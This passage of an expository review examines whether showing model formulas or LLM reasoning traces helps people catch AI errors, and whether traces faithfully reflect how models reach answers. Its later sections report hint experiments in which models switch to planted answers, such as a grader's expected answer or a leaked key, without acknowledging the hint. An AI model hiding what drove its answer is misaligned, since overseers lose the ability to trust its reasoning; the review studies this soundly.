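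Two coefficients and an adjustment also seem too few to overload people. If too many numbers were the problem, eight coefficients should have been worse than two, but in the first experiment the number of features made no significant difference to how much people corrected apartment 12 (F(1, 994) = 1.13, p = 0.288). The visible eight-feature model did produce the worst results on ordinary apartments, so overload may matter there.

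Another possibility is that the arithmetic made the price look justified. A participant could follow every step from three bathrooms to $1.5 million and find no mistake in the addition. The message would help in this case too, because it told people that something about the apartment needed more thought. The coefficients let people check the sum but not the apartment's value, and Fok and Weld would expect only checking the value to help.

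Whatever the cause, telling people where to look worked better than showing them more of the model. General warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

### What Rudin could reply

Rudin could point out that the researchers themselves found the model's mistake by looking at its coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say the coefficients made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd apartments. They add that this would have been harder with a black box.

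So transparency helped the investigators, who could make up any apartment, but hindered the users, who had to price the one apartment they were shown. Caruana's team was also investigating a model, rather than judging one patient's score, when it found the asthma term.

Seeing inside a model this small gave the investigators a modest advantage. They could have found the problem without that access by changing the number of bathrooms from one to three and watching the predicted price rise by $700,000.

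This reply defends only part of Rudin's argument, though. She also thinks that a judge who can see a formula is better able to adjust for what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. The two-feature model left out the number of bedrooms, which people could see on the screen, but they adjusted for it less when they could also see the formula. This is a problem for her claim, and publishing a risk score's formula without training judges to use it might not help them much.

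This result is not decisive, because the participants were laypeople who earned between $1 and $2.50 regardless of accuracy. A judge or a doctor has much more reason to think about a strange case, and knows more about the subject. The experiments also used only one linear model, one neighborhood and one kind of mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that the results might differ with experts, or with models such as decision trees and rule lists. If the model were a list of three rules, for example, a user might more easily see which facts it did not use.

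The researchers suggest that software could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their estimate first, or hide the coefficients until users request them. They tested only the warning directly, and they wrote it themselves, knowing which apartments were unusual. Real software would have to detect unusual cases on its own, and it would sometimes miss them or raise false alarms.

### What other experiments have found

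In a more recent experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, and offered a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. About half saw the curves of an additive model, the same general kind as the pneumonia model. Seeing the curves made no significant difference to accuracy or to whether people chose to use the model.

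The study replicated older work on people's reluctance to use algorithms, not the apartment experiments, and it had no large planted mistake for participants to find. It does show that people can improve on a model, since 68 participants beat it and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. But it gives no clear evidence that seeing the curves helped them.

The broadest recent evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It combines results from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether a review was positive or negative. Haag measured effects in standard deviations so that studies with different tasks could be compared.

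People with an AI's predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with the predictions alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.09 means the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people with predictions alone, where 50% would mean no advantage.

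Even that may be an overestimate, since the advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag notes that an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small, nonsignificant effect.

Haag's figures are for overall accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and explanations make people accept its right answers 5 percentage points more often but reject its wrong answers 10 points less often. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The meta-analysis also left out estimation tasks like those in the apartment experiments, and most of its studies used post-hoc explanations, so it provides little evidence about inherently interpretable models.

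Studies that report results separately for wrong advice are more useful here. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with explanations lowering the odds of an override by about 30% or raising them by about 20%. Explanations slightly improved people's overall use of the advice, but the paper warns against reading this as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

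Professional experience may not solve the problem either. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes experiments in which students and people who work in human resources chose job candidates. Wrong AI advice made their decisions worse, and adding heatmaps or charts didn't prevent this.

Explanations may make people more likely to accept an AI's wrong advice in some ways and less likely in others. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 people an AI's advice on classifying prices, with or without an explanation of which features mattered. They counted how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence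 and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more of these mistakes. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and the sense of responsibility, so it is less certain that these caused people to give up their right answers.

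## Science exam answers shown with and without the model's reasoning

The formula in the apartment experiments fitted on one line. Nobody can show users a language model's workings that way, but many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and chat programs display the trace or a summary of it. Readers who know the subject can check that text step by step, whether or not it records how the model reached its answer, but other readers can only judge how convincing it sounds.

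In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested readers who had little chance of solving the problems themselves. The researchers concluded that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and can make wrong answers harder to detect. Their figures only partly support the first claim and don't support the second.

### Five ways to show an answer

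The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who had studied these subjects, but not to the exam's level. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't work out the answer themselves, because anyone who can solve the problem doesn't need the explanation.

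The team put 25 people in each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, an older model that shows its full reasoning. Half of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the software chose the other four at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

Everyone saw the problem and R1's answer. The groups differed in what came with it:

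- **Answer only:** nothing else.
- **Full trace:** everything R1 wrote before its answer.
- **Summary:** a second model's summary of the trace, in under 250 words.
- **One-sided explanation:** a third model's account of why the answer was correct.
- **For and against:** that model's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

The model that wrote the one-sided explanations got the same instruction whether R1's answer was right or wrong, so when the answer was wrong, it had to argue for something false.

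One problem asks for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2 and offers four options. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. Replacing x with −x and adding the new integral to the original removes the exponential, because 1/(1 + eˣ) + 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) = 1. This leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which students can do by parts.

R1's trace contains this argument, but it derives the rule twice and continues for several lines after reaching the answer. The case against the answer is that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, or that a wrong sign in one step would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. R1 made neither mistake, but the reader still has to work that out.

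A rough estimate is a quicker way to check the answer. In this range x² cos x never rises above about 0.55, and dividing by 1 + eˣ makes it smaller. The range is about 3.14 wide, so the integral must be below 1.8. R1's answer is about 0.47, and the other three options are all above 4. This estimate justifies the answer without referring to how R1 found it, but none of the explanations for this problem included it.

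### Did the trace hide wrong answers?

The table shows how often each group accepted R1's answers. The last column is d′, which measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones. A d′ of zero means they can't tell them apart at all.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
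| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

People who saw the model's reasoning traces accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, and people who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%, which suggests that the traces didn't hinder detection. People who saw the traces also accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers. If the traces had persuaded people without informing them, both acceptance rates would have risen by similar amounts.

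Palod and colleagues rely mainly on a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 41.9% for the full trace. Yet they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer-only group. In a footnote, they acknowledge the answer-only group's higher rate and suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. The other groups knew just as little, so whatever they gained must have come from the explanations.

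The paper also says the arguments for and against were the only format that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, but according to its own table, the summary did this too.

People who saw the full trace accepted more wrong answers than people who saw arguments on both sides. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that a trace may be worse than another kind of explanation, even if it is no worse than no explanation. Only the one-sided explanation showed any sign of harm compared with the answer alone, and it raised acceptance of wrong answers by just 3.8 points.

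The trace group and the for-and-against group both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The main difference was that the for-and-against group was less willing to accept an answer as correct. Showing arguments on both sides is therefore safer when accepting a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose. Neither group was good at the task. The careful reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 answers had a d′ of 1.28, more than twice that of either group.

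### How much 25 people per group can show

Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The percentages are consistent with the answer-only group accepting the wrong answer in 52 of 96 judgements and the for-and-against group in 45, so the apparent benefit of seeing both sides is a difference of seven judgements.

If all the judgements were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points either way, twice the difference. The real margin is probably wider, because each person judged four wrong answers and some of the problems were the same for everyone. The comparison between the trace and the answer alone has a similar margin. The study therefore can't rule out that traces raise the acceptance of wrong answers by, say, 10 points, but it provides no evidence that they do. The increase in accepted right answers is only slightly larger than its margin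 of error.

The researchers made half of the answers wrong so that readers would have plenty of mistakes to catch. If the model were right 95% of the time, readers who behaved like the trace group would reject a quarter of the right answers, and 3.7% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. This is slightly better than the 5% they would get by accepting every answer.

### People who knew the problem

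Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem, and those who said they immediately knew the answer had to give it. This table shows how often people correctly judged R1's answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
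| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best when they saw only R1's answer, since they just had to compare it with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than a coin toss without an explanation and better with every kind of explanation.

Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against an answer to people who can't solve the problem, but in their results that group was most accurate with the full trace. The full trace also gave that group its lowest rate of false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9% with arguments for and against). The cells in the top row may contain very few judgements, so they may not show that long explanations confuse people who already know the answer. A score of 61.5%, for example, could come from 8 correct judgements out of 13.

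### The explanations people found helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model that had seen only the problem and the answer, so they couldn't have shown how R1 reached its answers. People's feeling that they understand how a model reached its answer is therefore a poor guide to whether they do.

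When people called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. The researchers infer that people get worse at spotting wrong answers as explanations become more convincing.

People rated the trace after they had judged the answer, so someone who had already rejected an answer may have called its trace unhelpful for that reason. An "unhelpful" trace is also only a weak sign that its answer is wrong. Based on the published rates, about 56% of the answers with "unhelpful" traces were wrong, compared with 50% of all the answers.

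### A larger experiment with logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment in which 559 people solved ten problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from a chat program. The program was right on five of the ten, so copying every answer would have given a score of 5.

| | Average score out of 10 | Trust in the system (1–5) | Own estimate of score |
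|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 3.61 | 7.92 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 3.80 | 7.91 |
| Summary | 6.11 | 3.83 | 8.07 |

All three groups did better than the program, so people caught some of its mistakes. The full-trace group did significantly worse than the other two and trusted the system more than people who saw only answers. This looks like the harm Palod's team was looking for, but the trace might not be the cause.

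The answers and summaries came from GPT-5, whose full traces are hidden, so the researchers took full traces from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. They picked problems on which both models did equally well, which matched the accuracy of the answers but not the quality of the writing. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The researchers meant the button to encourage independent thought, but it may also have affected the scores.

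The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is much cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both. The researchers had predicted that any kind of trace would improve performance, but the summary raised trust without significantly changing the score.

Every group overestimated its score by 1.7 to 2.4 problems. Within each group, people who thought they had done well scored barely higher than people who thought they had done badly. So asking users will not show whether the reasoning helped them.

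### Short problems with planted mistakes

People can be very good at finding errors in reasoning when the problems are easier. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants picked out the step with the planted error 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but 60.0% of the time when the model had not been told to reason.

The lower figure isn't a fair measure of how well people do without reasoning. Direct answers have no steps in which to plant an error, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well their procedure works for that format. The sample is also small. Some of the 50 participants saw the correct version, so 95.5% probably means 21 correct choices out of 22.

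Even so, these readers did far better than the ones who judged exam answers, probably mostly because of the problems they were given. Lim's team started with 140 candidates and kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six of the formats being compared. These were arithmetic word problems, short logic puzzles and questions about a passage that participants could read. The solutions were short, and most adults could check each step.

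The planted mistakes were also of a kind that is relatively easy to check for. Each flawed solution contained exactly one, either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. When R1 gets an entrance exam problem wrong, it may have chosen the wrong physical principle at the start and then applied it correctly, so someone who doesn't know the right principle won't find any line that looks wrong.

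The two studies are therefore reasonably consistent. A reasoning trace can justify an answer to people who can check its steps, but the exam study suggests that it helps other people a little at best.

Layout made a large difference even on these easy problems. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, people found the planted error only 57.1% of the time, although more participants preferred this format than any other. When the model filled in a general template, people found the error 52.2% of the time.

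Participants also disagreed about which step mattered most in a solution. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be a problem for anyone who plans to save time by checking only the important steps.

### Missing steps

A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong sum on the page, because the reader has to think of what should have been there.

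In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
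|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People missed about 60% of the omissions but only about a third of the other flaws. Some of the missed omissions may be reasonable to overlook, since ordinary explanations leave out obvious steps and a reader who fills one in easily might not call its absence an error. The researchers accept this but point out that the reader may also be filling in a false premise.

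Omissions seem to be common. When six models explained their verdicts on 200 situations, roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations were missing steps. GPT-5.2 labelled the explanations, and human annotators agreed with its labels on 92% of the cases they checked.

Having another model check the explanations doesn't solve the problem. The same six models detected between 30% and 68% of the planted omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. When asked a general question about errors, models found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. Listing the kinds of error in the prompt raised detection to 79% without increasing false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised it to 90%, but models then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

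Knowing what kind of problem to look for helped, as it did in the apartment experiments. Nobody has tested whether the list of error types would help human readers as much as it helped the models.

### Agreement with the conclusion

People may read an argument less carefully when they already like its conclusion. Park and colleagues found that people who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29). When an explanation was flawed, people who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.30 for people who caught it. The 4.08 was close to the 4.21 average for sound explanations.

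These figures could mean that agreement makes people careless, or equally that finding an error makes people doubt the verdict, as it should. Participants answered the question about errors before the one about agreement, and the researchers say their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. The results do show that people who miss a flaw still trust the model about as much as if there had been none.

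### Confident wording

Park's team also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" to sound confident or "might" and "perhaps" to hedge. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Tone had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

The researchers describe this as confident wording suppressing error detection, but the percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since they average 46% while the detection rates for the three kinds of flaw average 58%. Some of the drop may therefore be in false alarms, with confident wording making people less likely to report a flaw in any explanation. The researchers also report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that at least part of it was a real loss of detection.

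Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found a larger effect of stated confidence. Sixty-eight people each saw a model's answers to six factual questions, along with its reasoning. They accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of certainty, 84% when it ended with a statement of uncertainty, and 91% when it ended with neither. Each participant saw all three versions, so the contrast may have been more obvious than in Park's study, where each person read one explanation.

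People accepted 94% of the answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it had a planted flaw. Whether the 86% shows over-reliance depends on whether those answers were correct. In the example that Sun and colleagues publish, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still concludes, correctly, that it isn't a West Coast city, so someone who accepts that answer hasn't made a mistake.

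It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people asked for it. In their comments, participants said they used the steps to check the answer, and several wanted separate facts listed one at a time so they could see where bad information came in. One wrote that a wrong step would make them distrust the answer. Yet participants accepted most of the answers that came with flawed reasoning, perhaps because they already knew relevant facts, such as where Miami is.

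### Reasoning that crowds out what the reader knows

Often the best way to catch a model's mistake is to use knowledge the model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people who saw the model's reasoning used such knowledge less.

The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and earned a small sum for each correct decision. They learned from ten past cases and then judged 40 candidates. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI had the same two ratings for each candidate, education and experience. In the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

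One group saw only the AI's recommendation. A second saw brief reasoning and a third saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same facts | Agreement with AI, extra fact | Gain in accuracy from the extra fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The extra fact made everyone more accurate and more willing to disagree with the AI. But people who saw its reasoning stayed closer to its answers and gained less, and both differences in gain were statistically significant. Results did not clearly differ between longer and brief reasoning.

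Participants decided on each candidate before they saw the AI's decision. This precaution may have protected people in one of the apartment experiments, but here the reasoning still had an effect. The team avoided some other explanations by telling participants exactly what the AI lacked.

The loss is modest, though, and looks a little larger in the gain column than it was. The researchers report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was a good idea, so the groups shown reasoning started from a higher level and had less to gain. The task was also artificial, since a formula decided who deserved the job. An experienced manager might stick more firmly to a personal impression of a candidate, for better or worse.

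A doctor who has examined a patient, or a parole board that knows about a prisoner's rehabilitation, is in much the same position as these participants. It may be better not to show such readers the model's reasoning until they have written down what they know that the model doesn't. The experiment didn't test this, because participants recorded only a decision.

### Tools for reading a trace

Reasoning traces can run to more than a hundred steps, including dead ends and corrections. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users what makes such traces hard to check. The users complained that the traces were long and repetitive, and said they often couldn't tell which earlier statements a conclusion depended on. Some looked facts up in a browser as they read.

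The team then built ReasonDiag, a program that looks for errors and draws a map of the trace. It works like this:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, sorts them by purpose, such as planning or computing, and picks out those that make a checkable claim.
2. The model links each checkable sentence to the earlier ones it depends on.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims.
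4. A language model translates the logical steps into formulas, and a solver, a program for testing formulas, checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.
5. The screen shows suspect sentences in red, with lines to every later step that relies on them.

A user can click on a red step to see the evidence against it or the premises it was supposed to follow from. Earlier tools also drew traces as graphs, but ReasonDiag's developers say those tools didn't help users diagnose errors.

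The developers tested ReasonDiag's error finder on 13 traces, in which annotators had checked 1,171 sentences by hand. It found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged contained one. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag raises so many false alarms partly because it is designed to flag any claim for which it finds conflicting sources or none, and any conclusion that depends on an unstated assumption.

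The developers defend this choice by arguing that a missed error sends the user back to search the whole trace, while a false alarm requires only a quick check. That is reasonable for users who can tell a false alarm from a real error, but those who can't may reject a correct answer because of a red mark.

In one test session, a mathematics student used the map to work through a 97-step calculation. The final answer had a red outline, meaning that it depended on an earlier error. She followed the red line back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

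A machine-learning student examined a trace for the question of how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. He found a statistic that the model had first given with the words "I'm not sure" and later used as an established fact. He also found that the model had collected figures for one candidate, Roy White, and then dropped him without making the comparison. Most of Park's participants overlooked missing steps of this kind, but this one appeared on the map as a branch that led nowhere.

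Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on these two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the answer was correct. The developers conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but they describe no group that read the same traces as plain text. The ratings also measure people's opinions of the tool, not how many errors they found. Lim's participants thought highly of formats that led them to see errors that weren't there.

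When one step supports many later ones, the connecting lines on the map overlap, and one of the sixteen participants said it became impossible to tell which step led to which. Another said it still took a fair amount of reasoning to work out why a step was wrong, even after the tool had pointed to it.

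## Reasoning traces that do not show how the answer was reached

Checking a reasoning trace line by line tests the argument it presents, but that argument can leave out whatever decided the answer. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps making mistakes also needs to know how it reached its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small geometry problem to show how the argument in a trace can differ from the process that produced the answer.

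Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. In its trace, it normally calculates the third side as √(25 + 144) = √169 = 13 cm, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. If someone adds the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, the model may write the same steps, copy 32 into the last one and answer 32 cm without mentioning the added line.

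A careful reader would find the wrong step, because 5 + 12 + 13 is 30, and would blame bad arithmetic. But the added line caused the error, so training the model on more sums wouldn't fix it.

Hint experiments test whether a reasoning trace shows how a model reached its answer. Researchers ask the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the change, so it should appear in a faithful trace. Anyone who can send questions to a model and read its traces can run the test.

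Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they put worked examples before the question, and the right answer in every example had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Barez and colleagues report that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern but gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

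For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers tested newer models that write long traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Later tests got very different figures, though people still often quote these two.

### Twelve models and 10,276 changed answers

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with a hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

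| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

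Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size. The traces were least likely to mention the two hints that rely on social pressure. This is a problem for ordinary users, who are much more likely to tell a model what an expert thinks than to give it a stolen answer key.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what the Anthropic study found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies counted acknowledgements differently.

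Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rates ranged from 53.9% to 97.3%. Suppose a trace notes that the professor favours C, then argues for C on other grounds. A search for the word "professor" counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer may not.

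### A study of 11 models and over 9,000 cases

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure in a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials. With ordinary instructions, the models' responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Mehta concludes that about four-fifths of the influences on a model's answers go unreported.

The figure doesn't support that, because it counts every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one published example, the question asks what GDP stands for, and a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model answers "Gross Domestic Product", gives a correct reason and doesn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, but a trace can be faithful without mentioning things that didn't affect the answer.

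A better estimate comes from the paper's list of outcomes, which includes 382 trials in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. None came from the condition in which Mehta told the models to report hints, because every response there mentioned one. The other two conditions had 3,819 trials, so the rate there was about 10%. Even that may be too high, because a model will sometimes pick the hinted wrong answer on its own, and Mehta didn't ask the same questions without hints to check how often this happens.

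After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed a hint. The model said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials, which Mehta takes as evidence of deliberate omission. But the question revealed what to look for, and the hint was still in the conversation. When Mehta instructed models to check for hints in 220 trials that had none, they reported one 68.2% of the time. Mehta acknowledges in the limitations section that the question itself may have inflated the 99.4%.

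The same instruction is a poor way to deal with hints that models use without mentioning them. In a separate comparison, it lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that matched the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling the models only that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned hints.

### What a missing hint shows

A paired test like Young's is better, but it can still be wrong about a single case, because any extra sentence can change a model's answer when two options are nearly tied. A third run with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how often that happens, but Young's experiment didn't include one.

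*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) raises a more basic objection. A trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can list everything that happens in a large network. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual test on three small models, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention the hint. They then checked whether those traces still affected the answer.

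They did this by mixing and matching questions and traces. Here p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

effect through the trace = p(plain question, hinted trace) − p(plain question, plain trace)

direct effect = p(hinted question, plain trace) − p(plain question, plain trace)

Suppose a model gives option C a 10% chance after reading a plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. If the researchers replace that trace with the one it wrote when told that a professor favoured C, the chance rises to 40%, so the hint can add 30 points through the trace alone. If they instead keep the original trace and add the professor's opinion to the question, the chance rises to 25%, so the hint's direct effect is 15 points.

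With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so these traces helped shape the answer rather than just following a decision the model had already made. When a data tag gave the answer away, its direct effect on the answer was usually larger than its effect through the trace.

The result supports the view that traces are part of the computation, but a trace can still mislead a reader. A hint can change the arguments a model writes, and those arguments then push the model towards the hinted answer, while the text never mentions the hint. The reader sees several reasons for C and can't tell that the model would have written reasons for A if the prompt hadn't mentioned a professor.

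Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would name the professor was close to 90%. They took this as a sign that single traces leave things out for brevity. But 16 independent traces would give the same result if each had only a 13% chance of naming the professor, and someone who asks a question once sees only one trace.

Passing a hint test doesn't prove much either. Barez and colleagues point out that a trace can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. Adebayo and colleagues found the same limit with X-ray networks, where methods that could confirm a suspected reliance on a hospital tag were poor at revealing a reliance that nobody suspected.

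### Which steps influenced which

Even if a trace leaves nothing out, readers may misjudge how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), using 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for primary-school arithmetic problems.

They worked out which sentences influenced which as follows:

1. Choose a target sentence in the trace.
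2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave the rest as it was.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again, with the randomness in its output switched off.
4. Have a second model rate how similar the new sentence is to the old one, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less means that the deleted sentence mattered, and 8 or more means that it didn't.
5. Repeat for the other earlier sentences.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and picked which of four earlier sentences would change the target sentence if removed. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than 48% right, and neither a technical education nor familiarity with AI made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was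 right only about 40% of the time.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The obvious choice, the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is wrong.

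The example also shows why the 29% isn't as bad as it looks. Deleting the restatement makes no difference because the model can still read the length of a sprint in the original question. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next, but that doesn't mean it would have changed the answer of 540 metres, since Levy and colleagues measured only the influence on the next sentence. Their participants could probably have checked the arithmetic easily.

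The first wrong step in a trace isn't necessarily what made the answer wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives a triangle's third side as 16 cm and a few lines later adds 13 cm to the other two sides without comment. A reviewer who flags the 16 has found a real error in the text, but the answer is correct. The red lines in ReasonDiag have the same limitation, since they show which steps a language model judged to depend on each other logically, not which steps the model under review used.

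The only way to know whether a reasoning step affected the answer is to change the step and rerun the model, which requires access to the trace.

### What users of commercial systems see

Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the text their models produce before answering, only what seems to be a summary. DeepSeek does show R1's full trace, which often runs to pages even for simple problems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, speculate that OpenAI may have hidden the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, because they weren't very readable.

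A summary is one step further from the computation than the trace itself, and it can leave out the sentence that matters. In Young's rough keyword count across the 12 models, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Short answers normally leave out the working, so Young's claim that models "systematically suppress" the hint is too strong. Still, when the answer omits the hint, a user who reads only the answer can't see that the trace mentioned it. Young didn't test summaries, which might mention the hint more often.

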